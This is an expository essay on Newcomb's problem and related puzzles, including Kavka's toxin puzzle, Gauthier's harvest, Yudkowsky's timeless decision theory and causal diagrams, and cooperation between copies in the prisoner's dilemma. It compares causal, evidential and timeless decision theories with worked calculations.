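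One-boxers don't need every act under a good policy to be rational. In Parfit's robbery, burning your manuscripts is a side effect of the drug. The robber has no interest in them, whereas Newcomb's predictor is interested in the very act whose rationality is in dispute. Your refusal to open the safe is the part of the robbery that resembles Newcomb's problem, and a sober person would be just as secure if the robber could tell that she would refuse. A one-boxer could give up the general principle and keep a narrower one, on which an act is rational if people who would perform it do better because others foresee *that act*. Parfit would reject this too, since he thinks a sober person who ignored the robber's threat would be acting irrationally.

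It is also consistent to advise someone to acquire a disposition and then criticize what she does because of it, because acquiring the disposition and acting on it are separate acts with separate effects. Darwall points out that act-consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, have long said something similar about morality. Someone who calculates the consequences of everything she does may be incapable of love or friendship, and may do less good as a result. A consequentialist can advise her to become less calculating and still think that some of what she later does out of love is wrong.

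### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case that is closer to Newcomb's problem. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you do. If so, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, and you can keep it even if you never drink the toxin. The contract rules out tricks such as seeing a hypnotist or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

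You would happily be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can see this before midnight, so you expect not to drink, and you can't intend to do something while planning not to do it. Kavka concludes that you have every reason to intend to drink and no reason to drink. He compares intentions to beliefs, which we can't choose for their benefits because our evidence constrains what we believe. Our reasons for acting constrain what we intend in the same way.

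A causal theorist can say that you have good reason to be a one-boxer before the prediction is made, since one-boxers can expect to get the $1,000,000, but no reason to take only one box afterwards. Joyce's Rachel seems to reason this way when she wishes she were the type to refuse the $1,000 and takes it anyway.

The two games differ in what they reward. The scanner checks only your state of mind at midnight, so you get the million and stay healthy if you sincerely intend to drink and then change your mind at noon. Newcomb's predictor, however, will probably have foreseen a change of mind in front of the boxes, even if you sincerely intended to take only one. Kavka also considers whether you could persuade yourself that winning depends on drinking, as some people persuade themselves that winning depends on taking one box. He rules this out by adding that you are the first person to receive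 the offer, or that past winners drank less often than past losers.

So the toxin puzzle isn't decision-determined, and a one-boxer can agree with Kavka about it without giving up one-boxing. The puzzle is more like Newcomb's problem for an agent who can foresee all her own choices. She can intend at midnight only what she will later do, so she gets the million only if she is the type to drink the toxin.

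Some philosophers believe that even ordinary people can win the billionaire's money, because a rational intention to drink makes drinking rational. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects two arguments for this view. One is Gauthier's, and the other is that forming the intention amounts to making yourself a promise.

### Gauthier's harvest

In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, which Greene quotes, Gauthier counts a disposition as rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. He counts an act as rational if it expresses such a disposition. He wanted to show that it is rational for someone to keep an agreement even when she would gain by breaking it.

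Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues for this with a story adapted from David Hume. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later. We would both do better harvesting together than alone. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, I don't care about you, and nobody there will hear how I behaved. Once you have helped me, helping you would be work for me with no benefit. You can see that I won't help you, so you don't help me either, and we both harvest alone.

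I could avoid this by sincerely assuring you that I will return your help, and I would be better off even after returning it. But I can't be sincere if I think I will have no good reason to keep my word. Gauthier concludes that I have misunderstood my reasons. If I aim for my life to go well, and I succeed in doing what my reasons support, it would be strange if I could expect my life to go worse than it might have.

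He suggests that I compare whole courses of action. The best one I can choose is to give the assurance and honor it. Giving it and then breaking it would leave me better off, but I can't choose that course as a whole, because an assurance I planned to break wouldn't be sincere. When your crops ripen, my reason for helping is that helping is part of the best course I could have chosen.

Gauthier rejects the reply that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do in this situation. He argues that being rational doesn't limit what I can do in the way that being a poor liar does, because I am able to help you and would if I thought I had enough reason to. Yudkowsky similarly answered Joyce that only Rachel's own decision prevented her from refusing the $1,000.

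But when your crops are ready, I have already given my assurance and received your help. I now only have to choose whether to spend the week working for you, and a causal theorist will say that I should judge this choice by what it can still affect. Gauthier admits that, because we deliberate at different times, no account of our reasons can guarantee that acting on them will make our lives go as well as possible.

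As Greene restates it, Gauthier's proposal is that you should perform an act if, at some earlier time, following a plan that included it would have maximized expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan before the forecast is to take one box, but between the forecast and your choice, the best plan is to take both. Gauthier's rule leaves open which of these times counts, so it recommends one-boxing only if there is a further reason to judge plans from before the forecast.

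### The bomb and the coconut

Gauthier's view is least attractive when applied to threats. He argued that if it was rational to intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack, it would also be rational to retaliate when deterrence failed, although he agreed that doing so would be pointless and suicidal. David Lewis accepted that the intention could be rational but denied that retaliation would be.

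Parfit makes the same point with two people on a desert island who can each tell what the other intends. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The potential slave's best hope of staying free is to become someone who ignores threats, and he becomes one. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut.

Gauthier first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die, but he later revised his view. Parfit distinguishes three versions of it:

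| It is rational to act on a disposition if... | Is it rational to refuse the coconut? |
|---|---|
| you acquired it because you reasonably expected it to improve your life | Yes |
| you still have reason to believe that acquiring it improved your life | Yes, if it saved your life on an earlier occasion |
| you have reason to believe that having it is improving your life now | No |

The last version gives the sensible answer about the coconut, but Parfit points out that it creates a problem for Gauthier. Being trustworthy helps you while you are negotiating an agreement, but once you have to keep your side and could secretly break it, being trustworthy may only cost you money. Someone who became a one-boxer before the forecast is in the same position. Her disposition has already affected the forecast by the time she sees the boxes, and if we count only what it causes from then on, it loses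 her $1,000.

Under another test, from Gauthier's 1994 paper, acting on an intention is never rational if you expect it to leave you worse off than if you had never formed the intention, as MacIntosh (2013) summarizes it. Returning your neighbor's help passes because you still do better than you would have by harvesting alone, but retaliating after a failed threat doesn't, because you expect to end up worse off than if you had never intended to retaliate. Greene describes this as a retreat, since the revised theory still does well in problems about assurances but does badly in problems about threats.

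One-boxing passes the test for someone who formed her intention before the forecast, because she can expect far more than if she had remained a two-boxer. It fails for someone who first hears of the game after the forecast. On the causal comparison, if she forms the intention to take one box and acts on it, she ends up $1,000 worse off than if she had never formed it. Gauthier's revision therefore doesn't help the one-boxer with the standard version of Newcomb's problem, in which you learn about the forecast only when you are offered the boxes.

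### When a theory recommends its rival

Gauthier's argument originally started from the ordinary self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if you can expect it to be best for you. He argued that believing his theory instead would be best for you, and concluded that his theory was true. Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the self-interest theory is false, its implications about what to believe don't matter.

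The same applies to a CDT agent who rewrites herself to take one box. If CDT is right about which acts are rational, one-boxing remains irrational after the change, and if CDT is wrong, the fact that it recommends the change is no evidence that one-boxing is rational. A one-boxer can still object that CDT recommends its own replacement, but needs another argument to show that the replacement is correct.

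Gauthier later argued for his view without starting from the self-interest theory. Parfit thinks Gauthier was still relying on the benefits of believing the view, and a useful belief can be false. Suppose a demon rewards everyone who believes that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally. The reward wouldn't make the belief true, and Gauthier had already agreed that a demon could reward false beliefs about rationality.

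Darwall traces the dispute between Parfit and Gauthier to their different starting points. Parfit starts with an aim, such as making your life go well, and uses it to assess both acts and dispositions. If a disposition can serve the aim while one of the acts it leads to doesn't, we have no reason to expect the two assessments to match. The Inheritance Principle makes more sense if we start with an ideal of the rational person and work out what she should do, as Kant tried to derive moral duties from the idea of a good will. Darwall finds a tension in Gauthier's position, because the concern with utility that motivates it also gives us a way to assess acts directly.

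Yudkowsky's one-boxer has the same difficulty. She recommends her procedure because it makes people rich, and a causal theorist will ask why she doesn't judge acts by the same standard.

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019) argue for one-boxing on the grounds that a rational person's intentions and choices fit together over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing. A golfer needs to follow through to swing well, even though the ball has already gone. Likewise, a player's choice in Newcomb's problem belongs to the same extended process as the states of mind on which the prediction was based. This explains why the prediction and the choice usually match. A causal theorist can reply that a golfer who could stop immediately after a perfect stroke would lose nothing, and that the follow-through matters only because real golfers can't do this.

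### Abby's four lotteries

Yudkowsky questions how much we should trust the feeling that leaving $1,000 behind is absurd. Gibbard and Harper relied on such a feeling when they argued against one-boxing, and Yudkowsky replies that an act can seem absurd because of a flaw in the person judging it. He doesn't try to derive the rationality of one-boxing from the Inheritance Principle.

He imagines Abby, whose brain has a bug. Whenever she has exactly four options, she picks the one that comes first in alphabetical order. Suppose she can choose one of these lotteries:

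| Lottery | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Eight percent chance of winning $100 | $8 |
| Fifty percent chance of winning $1,000 | $500 |
| Ninety percent chance of winning $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Ten percent chance of winning $10 | $1 |

Abby takes an eight percent chance of $100 over a ninety percent chance of $10,000. This feels sensible to her, and she would feel ridiculous choosing otherwise. She explains why with a principle she calls alphabetical dominance.

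She can still discover that something is wrong. Without the ten percent lottery, she has three options and chooses the one worth $9,000. Adding the nearly worthless lottery therefore costs her $8,992 on average, which conflicts with her belief that a wise chooser should never do worse for having more options. By comparing how she chooses with and without the bug, she can see that she would be better off without it.

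Yudkowsky then supposes that Abby accepts all this but still insists that taking the ninety percent lottery would be irrational, even though it would be better to be someone who took it. Causal theorists say the same about one-boxing. We think Abby understands her mistake but hasn't corrected it.

The flaw may also affect how she thinks about correcting it. If she compares four procedures, she may choose the buggy one because its description comes first alphabetically. A friend could help by asking her to compare only two. According to Yudkowsky, CDT agents have a similar problem in judging anything they do after the forecast. Beforehand, they can see the benefit of becoming one-boxers, but once the predictor has finished, they think it is too late to change or even to become people who would change. To persuade them, a one-boxer has to reach them before the predictor does or appeal to some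 other belief they hold. That might be the belief that nobody should want fewer options, which conflicts with the fact that a CDT agent would be better off without the option of taking both boxes.

Abby's story is a good warning against relying on a feeling of absurdity, and it applies to one-boxers too, since their feelings about leaving a million dollars behind could be mistaken. But Abby is only partly comparable to a causal theorist. We can see that her choice is bad just by looking at the four lotteries, without considering what kind of person she is, whereas two-boxing looks bad only if we let the contents of box B vary with the choice. Abby would also have to ignore the consequences of her choice to defend it, while a causal theorist defends two-boxing by its consequences.

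### A black hole heading for Earth

Yudkowsky next raises the stakes. A black hole is on its way to destroy the Earth, and box B either contains a device that would deflect it or is empty. Because $1,000 would hardly matter in such a situation, he puts a weaker deflector in box A. The one in box A has a 5% chance of working, and the one that may be in box B has a 99% chance. If the devices work independently and we can use both, the chances of saving the Earth are:

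| | Box B contains a deflector | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 99% | 0% |
| Take both boxes | 99.05% | 5% |

The dominance argument still favors taking both boxes, since this gives the Earth a better chance whichever choice was predicted. With a perfect predictor, though, one-boxers save the Earth 99% of the time and two-boxers only 5%. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the figures are about 89% and 14%.

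Yudkowsky asks what you would want someone to do if she faced this choice on behalf of humanity. If you feel tempted to be "irrational" and take one box, he suspects that you were never really a causal decision theorist. You may have focused less on your idea of rationality and more on the outcome once the Earth, and not just money, was at stake.

He also imagines a thoroughly causal agent who announces that he will take both boxes while a horrified one-boxer pleads with him. The agent agrees that he should have changed his procedure in advance, saying "Alas for humanity that I did not consider the problem in advance!" He even agrees that if he now falsely believed he could affect box B, it would have been full all along. But he doesn't believe this, so the box is empty.

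The example makes two-boxing hard to watch, but a causal theorist can explain why. Before the box is open, we would be delighted to hear that the chooser had decided to take only box B, because this would be strong evidence that the Earth was safe. But we can hope for this news without thinking that the chooser ought to take only box B. Similarly, in the case of the CGTA gene, we would be alarmed to hear that a friend had decided to chew gum, but we wouldn't advise her to stop.

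One-boxers believe the black hole case differs from the gum case because the deflector's presence depends on the chooser's decision in a way that a gene's presence doesn't. If they are right, we have good reason to want the chooser to take one box. But the black hole case doesn't establish that difference, and raising the stakes doesn't make it easier to prove.

### A theory of the act itself

Before he introduces Abby, Yudkowsky claims only that CDT is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes some from real life. He says he can't claim to have proved that CDT is irrational, or that Gloria is more rational than a CDT agent on decision-determined problems. He leaves readers to judge, at least for now, how much reflective inconsistency has to do with rationality.

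The remaining disagreement may be only about words. If a tree falls in a forest and nobody hears it, there are vibrations in the air but no experience of hearing. Once we have said that, asking whether the tree made a sound adds nothing. Perhaps asking whether two-boxing is "rational" also adds nothing once we know that CDT recommends it and that CDT agents who think ahead turn themselves into one-boxers.

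Yudkowsky doesn't accept this. Two people can agree on both facts and still choose differently in front of the boxes. If lives depended on the choice, they would hope to persuade each other by argument. He also notes that someone who never believed CDT may not care what it recommends about its own replacement.

He therefore looks for a theory that agrees with CDT on action-determined problems and with Gloria on decision-determined ones, and that follows from simple principles that are attractive in their own right. CDT would be a special case of this theory that works when nobody predicts the agent. With such a theory, Yudkowsky thinks we could confidently call one-boxing rational. In an earlier essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he acknowledged the common view that it is easy to find verbal arguments for one-boxing but much harder to produce coherent mathematics that recommends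 it without giving absurd answers elsewhere.

Such a theory would make the Inheritance Principle unnecessary. An agent who first learned of the game after the forecast could compare her two acts and find that taking only box B had the higher expected value, even if she had never made a plan or changed her procedure. To get that result, the theory has to assign a different probability to box B being full under each act, although neither act causes it to be full. It also has to assign the same probability to her having the CGTA gene whether or not she chews gum.

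## How timeless decision theory computes the one-box answer

Yudkowsky changes the causal diagram the agent reasons with and leaves the expected-value formula almost the same. With the new diagram, the probability that the box is full varies with her choice, but the probability that she has the gene does not.

### Seeing a wet sidewalk and making one

A causal diagram has a node for each thing you are uncertain about and arrows from causes to their direct effects. Yudkowsky borrows the method from Judea Pearl's book *Causality* and illustrates it with the example of a sidewalk. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the sidewalk is wet, which affects whether it is slippery.

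Once you know that it isn't raining and that the sprinkler is on, you learn nothing more about how wet the sidewalk is by learning the season. Rain and the sprinkler *screen off* the season from the wetness. This holds only if the influences left out of the diagram are independent of one another. If two nodes stay correlated after you have learned all their causes in the diagram, the diagram is missing something.

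The diagram also separates observing from acting. If you see a wet sidewalk, you should think rain more likely. If you pour a bucket of water on the sidewalk, you shouldn't. To predict what happens when someone *makes* a node take a certain value, Pearl deletes every arrow leading into that node and then sets the value by hand:

P(rain | you see that it is wet) > P(rain)

P(rain | you make it wet) = P(rain)

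EDT uses probabilities conditional on the act, while CDT uses probabilities under an intervention that sets the act. In Newcomb's problem, your state of mind at 7 a.m. affects both the prediction and your later act. CDT deletes the causal arrow from your state of mind to your act, which leaves no connection between the act and the contents of box B. In the gum case, it deletes the arrow from the gene to chewing, so chewing is no longer evidence of the gene.

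### Two calculators

Suppose I roll a die, write the result on two slips of paper, and send one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. A friend in each place rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The sums are correlated, because a high sum in Mongolia is evidence of a high number on the slips. But if you know the number on the slips, learning the sum in Mongolia doesn't help you predict the sum on Neptune.

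Now suppose there is a calculator in each place, and both will display the product of 678 and 987 at the same moment. You have inspected every transistor in both machines and found that they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but someone trustworthy has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think these are equally likely.

You now know the full physical state of both machines, so an ordinary causal diagram treats their displays as independent. This implies a 25% chance that Mongolia will show 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. You might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, and the same for one that pays $10 if Neptune shows 669,168. But you shouldn't pay even ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 only if both happen, although it would be worth $25 at those odds.

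The machines can't be signaling to each other, since no signal travels faster than light. Their shared history in the same factory can't explain the correlation either, since you have already inspected what the factory produced. You are uncertain only about the arithmetic, so Yudkowsky adds a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. The diagram then gives a 50% chance that both machines show 669,186, a 50% chance that both show 669,168, and no chance that they disagree.

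Altair makes the same point with two calculating devices in ancient Mexico and China, whose builders' ancestors had been out of contact for thousands of years.

The new node behaves much like an ordinary cause, even when the calculators are unreliable. In his forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines three calculators computing 123 × 456. If two display 56,088 and the third displays 56,086, you would conclude that the answer is probably 56,088 and that the third calculator has a fault. You would also expect a fourth calculator to display 56,088. The node, which he calls "Platonic," represents our ignorance of what follows from things we already know. He doesn't think that a number physically affects the calculators, and someone who could see every logical consequence of her beliefs wouldn't need the node.

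Yudkowsky distinguishes a *computation* from an *algorithm*. Multiplication is an algorithm, and its output depends on the numbers you give it. Multiplying 678 by 987 is a computation, and it has the same output wherever anyone carries it out.

### The decision as a computation

Suppose Andy's mind runs on a computer, so that the predictor can copy it exactly. She copies Andy and his surroundings just after 7 a.m. and runs the copy. The copy hears a recording saying that she has already decided whether to fill box B, and then it chooses. She fills the real box B if the copy takes only its own box B. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording and chooses.

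You could know every detail of Andy's state at 7 a.m. and still be unsure what he will do, just as you were unsure what the calculators would display. But you would expect him to do the same as the copy. Yudkowsky accordingly adds a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with two arrows leading out of it:

output of the computation → the copy's choice → contents of box B

output of the computation → Andy's own choice at 8 a.m.

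He calls this a *timeless decision diagram*. It describes what to believe, and accepting it doesn't commit someone to choosing by TDT.

Yudkowsky thinks causal theorists already reason in this way about everyone except themselves. Suppose Bob, a causal theorist, watches a thousand games. Whenever a player takes only box B, he expects the box to be full. When his own turn comes, he treats his choice as independent of its causes and decides that the contents of the box have nothing to do with what he chooses. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) attributes this exception to the CDT agent's causal model of the game, which leaves out her own decision procedure.

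This can cost Bob more than the million. Suppose the predictor has filled box B in 63 of the last 100 games, and Bob takes 63% as his own chance of finding it full. Besides the usual two buttons, he now has a third, which takes both boxes and bets $100 that box B is full. The bet pays $500 if it is. Bob values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so he presses the third button, finds the box empty, and loses his $100.

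A more careful causal theorist would first notice that she is going to take both boxes, conclude that box B is probably empty, and refuse the bet. Yudkowsky accepts that an agent who knows her own decision in advance will predict its result correctly. The causal theorist still disagrees with him about what would have happened if she had taken only box B.

### The procedure

A TDT agent carries out these steps:

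1. List the possible outputs of the computation you are now carrying out.
2. For each output, suppose that the computation gives it, and use the diagram to work out what follows wherever anyone runs or predicts that computation.
3. Calculate the expected value on that supposition.
4. Give the output with the highest expected value.

In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky describes the procedure only informally. He postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add further steps, related to Jeffrey's idea that a choice should still look best once you have made it. According to the abstract, the paper also covers the prisoner's dilemma, but it has no section on the topic.

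*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* contains a short formula, which in the notation used so far is roughly:

T(A) = Σ P(if this computation gave output A, then Cᵢ would happen) × V(A & Cᵢ)

Timeless decision theory's formula looks like Gibbard and Harper's formula for CDT, except that it replaces "if I did A" with "if this computation gave output A." To work out the probability, the agent cuts any arrows leading into the computation's node and sets the node to A. CDT does the same to the node for the physical act.

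In step 2, Andy has to suppose that a fixed computation gives an output other than its actual one. Philosophers call such a supposition a *logical counterfactual*. If his computation in fact outputs "take only box B," then its outputting "take both" is as impossible as 678 × 987 equaling 669,168. Yudkowsky admits that a TDT agent imagines impossible worlds whenever she makes a choice, but until she has decided, she doesn't know which of them are impossible. Bob, by contrast, imagines taking one box while an exact copy of him takes two, and he could see at the time that this is impossible.

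Yudkowsky also argues that deliberating has a point even when its output is already settled, because the deliberation is what settles it. He imagines an alien author who writes a novel and has living people act it out, with hidden machines that steer events back to the plot whatever anyone decides, so that choices make no difference to the ending. Our world, as far as we know, has no such machines, and later events depend on what people decide even if physics determines their decisions.

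### Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor

If Andy's computation outputs "take only box B," the copy takes one box, the predictor fills box B, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If it outputs "take both," the copy takes both, and Andy gets $1,000. He therefore takes only box B.

A real predictor might not run an exact copy of the agent's computation. To model a predictor who is usually right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and assigns the arrow a probability, a solution he calls somewhat ad hoc. If the agent is unsure whether the predictor's method matches her computation at all, he says she should still take only box B if the probability of a match is significant, and we can calculate how large it has to be.

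Let q be the probability that the prediction tracks the agent's computation. Otherwise, the predictor fills box B with some probability r that has nothing to do with the computation. For each output, the expected value is:

T(one box) = q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × r × $1,000,000

T(both boxes) = (1 − q) × r × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms with r are the same in both lines, so they cancel when we subtract:

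T(one box) − T(both boxes) = $1,000,000q − $1,000

One-boxing is better when q is greater than 0.001. It doesn't matter how generous the predictor is when she isn't tracking the agent's computation.

This agrees with the threshold for EDT. Suppose that r is 50%, as if the predictor tossed a coin whenever she wasn't tracking the agent. Half of her coin tosses give the right answer, so her overall accuracy is q + (1 − q)/2, or (1 + q)/2. When q is 0.001, her accuracy is 50.05%. A predictor with 90% accuracy has a q of 0.8, which gives:

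| | Prediction tracks the computation (80%) | Coin toss (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $500,000 on average | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $501,000 on average | $101,000 |

These totals match those in the evidential calculation because here the choice is evidence about the box only through the agent's computation. EDT and TDT disagree if the link has another source. Suppose the predictor looks only at your blood type, which you don't know, and fills the box for people with type O because they usually take one box. If the correlation is strong enough, EDT recommends one-boxing, at least without the tickle defense. TDT recommends taking both boxes, since your computation has no influence on your blood type and q is zero.

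Yudkowsky also describes a game in which the predictor usually forecasts your choice but, 10% of the time, waits to see what you take and then fills box B accordingly. If you don't know which will happen, even CDT recommends one-boxing, because a 10% chance of causing box B to hold the million is worth $100,000. Suppose that, before any forecast, a friend offers to tell you which kind of round this will be. A CDT agent expects a 90% chance of hearing that the predictor will move first, in which case she would take both boxes. The predictor would foresee this and leave box B empty.

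She therefore averages 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900 if she hears the news and gets $1,000,000 if she covers her ears, so she would pay up to $899,100 not to hear a true and relevant fact. A TDT agent takes only box B in both kinds of round and loses nothing by hearing the news.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom invented a harder version, the Meta-Newcomb problem. Someone who has never been wrong tells you that either you will take both boxes and the predictor will move after you, or you will take only box B and the predictor has already moved. If a CDT agent expects to take both boxes, it thinks its choice will affect what is in box B, so it should take only box B. If it expects to take only box B, it thinks the contents are settled, so it should take both. TDT avoids this circle because the contents of box B depend on the agent's computation no matter when the predictor moves.

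Yudkowsky claims that only a TDT agent can test her predictions in the obvious way, by trying something different once and seeing what happens. A CDT agent who expects box B to be empty could take it alone out of curiosity, and he would find a million dollars. The causal theorist answers that in a fair test, some force unknown to the predictor would push the agent's hand onto the one-box button. The agent would then get nothing, as CDT predicts. Both are right about the test they describe. Yudkowsky agrees that no observation can show what would have followed from a decision nobody made, so these experiments can't show which theory is right.

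### Chewing gum and the tickle defense

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem Newcomblike if your action provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effect. Both the gum case and Newcomb's problem fit this definition, but TDT treats them differently because the evidence comes from different sources.

Yudkowsky first asks how chewing gum could be evidence of having the CGTA gene. If everyone followed CDT, everyone who read the research would chew gum, with or without the gene, so chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. He therefore supposes that the gene affects which decision procedure people have. People without it run a computation E, which follows EDT and outputs "don't chew." People with it run a computation X, which outputs "chew." Louie doesn't know whether he has the gene.

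In Louie's diagram, the gene has an arrow to abscesses. It also has an arrow to his act, because it determines which computation his brain runs. It has no arrow to the output of E or X. The gene can make Louie's brain run X but can't affect what X outputs, just as a factory can build a calculator that multiplies 678 by 987 but can't change the product.

Louie now asks what would happen if X gave a different output. The probability that he has the gene stays the same, so he makes the same calculation as CDT and should chew. If he realizes that he is running X, he can infer that he has the gene, but chewing still lowers his risk from 99% to 89%.

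Like any observer, Louie still believes that if he decides to chew, he probably has the gene. An EDT agent treats this as a reason not to chew. Yudkowsky replies that if X's output had been to avoid gum, everybody would be avoiding it, and avoiding it would no longer be a sign of good genes. Imagining that Louie alone refuses gum while everyone else who runs X chews it would mean giving one computation two different outputs.

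The calculation works only if Louie sets the output of X directly, as the later formula requires. The 2010 paper says only that the agent calculates expected utility "conditional upon" the output, which could also mean treating the output as evidence. On that reading, an agent unsure which computation she runs could infer her genes from her choice, and TDT would lose its advantage over EDT.

Defenders of EDT can recommend chewing too if they use the tickle defense, which relies on the agent noticing an urge to chew. Ellery Eells extended this defense to people who notice no urge. He argued that a gene can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows these, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the same defense applies to Newcomb's problem,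 since whatever allows the predictor to foresee a rational choice must also work through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who knows them therefore takes both boxes, a result Eells welcomed.

Even on its own terms, the defense may not bring the agent to that point. Brian Skyrms assumed that the evidential link between act and box weakens as she becomes surer of what she will do. The link is strong while she is undecided, so she starts to lean toward one box. Her growing certainty then weakens the link until taking one box raises the probability of a full box by only 0.001. The two acts now have equal value, so she stops there, nearly but not quite decided on one box. Huttegger describes other plausible models of deliberation without this problem. He thinks that in those models EDT and CDT conflict only when an agent doesn't expect to be fully effective.

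Eells and Jeffrey assess the options when deliberation is ending and the agent nearly knows her choice. TDT also relies on self-knowledge, but its agent assesses the options earlier, while her choice is still open. If she knows how her decision process starts out, she already has all the information about her genes that her choice could reveal. But she doesn't yet know the process's output, so that output can still be evidence about what the predictor's copy did, just as one calculator's display is evidence about the other's.

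### Three ways to edit one diagram

The 2010 paper describes TDT mostly in words, so Altair compares it with its rivals more formally. On this account, all three theories maximize expected value and differ only in how they change the causal diagram before reading off the probabilities. Applied to the problems in this section, the changes give these answers:

| | Change to the diagram | Newcomb's problem | Gum case | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
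|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | None | One box | Don't chew (without the tickle defense) | Cooperate |
| CDT | Cut the arrows into the act | Both boxes | Chew | Defect |
| TDT | Add a node for the agent's computation, with arrows to everything that runs it; then treat that node as the decision and cut the arrows into it | One box | Chew | Cooperate |

Altair describes the added nodes as an addendum to CDT. If nothing else runs or predicts the agent's computation, the added node has an arrow only to her act, and TDT and CDT give the same answer, as Yudkowsky wanted.

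### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a CDT agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The CDT agent defects. A TDT agent treats both moves as the output of one computation. The agent gets 2 if that computation outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect," so the agent cooperates.

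Yudkowsky's theory draws on the idea of *superrationality*, which Douglas Hofstadter developed in columns such as *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983). Hofstadter argued that if reasoning leads him to cooperate, it will lead every other rational person to cooperate too, because he reasons no differently from them. He was expressing a faith that reasoning is universal, and the post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* quotes his insistence that his argument is "not an endorsement of any mystical kind of causality." Fourny (2017) later formalized the idea for symmetric games and proved that superrational outcomes meet two standards of rationality that Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass had set for players who take their choices to be interdependent.

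Faith in universal reasoning is a lot to ask of a stranger. Altair instead has the agent draw a separate node for each decision procedure the opponent might be using, and attach probabilities to them. Let q be the probability that the opponent runs the same computation as the agent, and suppose that otherwise the opponent cooperates with a fixed probability r. The expected payoffs are:

T(cooperate) = 2q + 2(1 − q)r

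T(defect) = 1 + 2(1 − q)r

Cooperating is better by 2q − 1, so a TDT agent cooperates only if q is above one half. This threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem because defecting gains 1 and the opponent's cooperation is worth only 2, whereas the million is worth a thousand times the contents of box A. If the agent knows that her opponent always cooperates, q is zero and she defects. A TDT agent who thinks most people reason differently from her will therefore defect against most people.

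A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* found a way to exploit this kind of cooperation. In the commenter's example, you must submit a program to play one round of the game. If both programs cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing. The other programs all run TDT, and each is equally likely to face yours or another TDT program. They all have access to the program you submitted.

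If you submit a CDT program, it will defect. Each TDT program calculates that cooperating yields an average of 2.5, half of 5, while defecting would lead the other TDT programs to defect too and yield only 1. So the TDT programs cooperate, and your CDT program gets 6, whereas a TDT program would have gotten 5. Whichever theory you follow, you do better by submitting the CDT program. If you had to play in person and could rewrite yourself, you would stop following TDT before the game.

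Yudkowsky replied that the example falls outside the class of problems for which he had claimed reflective consistency. The TDT programs respond to how your program's move depends on theirs, so a different program faces different payoffs for the same move. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might refuse to cooperate with anyone who submits a CDT program, which would remove the incentive to submit one, but he called who moves first in such negotiations an open problem. He thus kept his original claim but conceded that TDT, as it stood, had no settled answer for games in which the players reason about one another's reasoning.

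Computer scientists have obtained similar cooperation by letting programs read each other's source code. As Altair reports, Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how a program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and with no other program. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev described a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. Given enough time to search for proofs, two such programs cooperate even if their code differs. But Slepnev's program also cooperates with opponents who would cooperate no matter what, whereas a TDT agent would defect against them. Altair left open whether anyone could formalize TDT in this setting.

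### Spohn's causal route to one box

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argues that causal decision theorists can take one box without giving up their theory. An ordinary decision model lists the available acts and their effects but leaves out what causes the agent to act. Spohn adds a *reflexive* model, which also represents how the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause the act. He uses it to justify both one-boxing and drinking the toxin in Kavka's puzzle.

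Spohn's diagram resembles Andy's. The agent's beliefs, desires and intentions affect both her act and a good predictor's forecast. If she can treat these mental states as part of what she is deciding, then forming the intention to take one box *causes* the predictor to fill box B. The extra arrow in Spohn's diagram is therefore an ordinary causal one, and he needs no node for an abstract computation.

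But causes come before their effects, so Spohn's argument works best for an agent who already has the intention before the forecast is made. A two-boxer already agrees that such an agent should intend to take one box. The argument is less clearly helpful to someone who first hears of the game when the boxes are in front of her, because an intention she forms then comes too late to cause the forecast. Yudkowsky's node is not an event in time, so it can link her choice to a forecast made before she was born.

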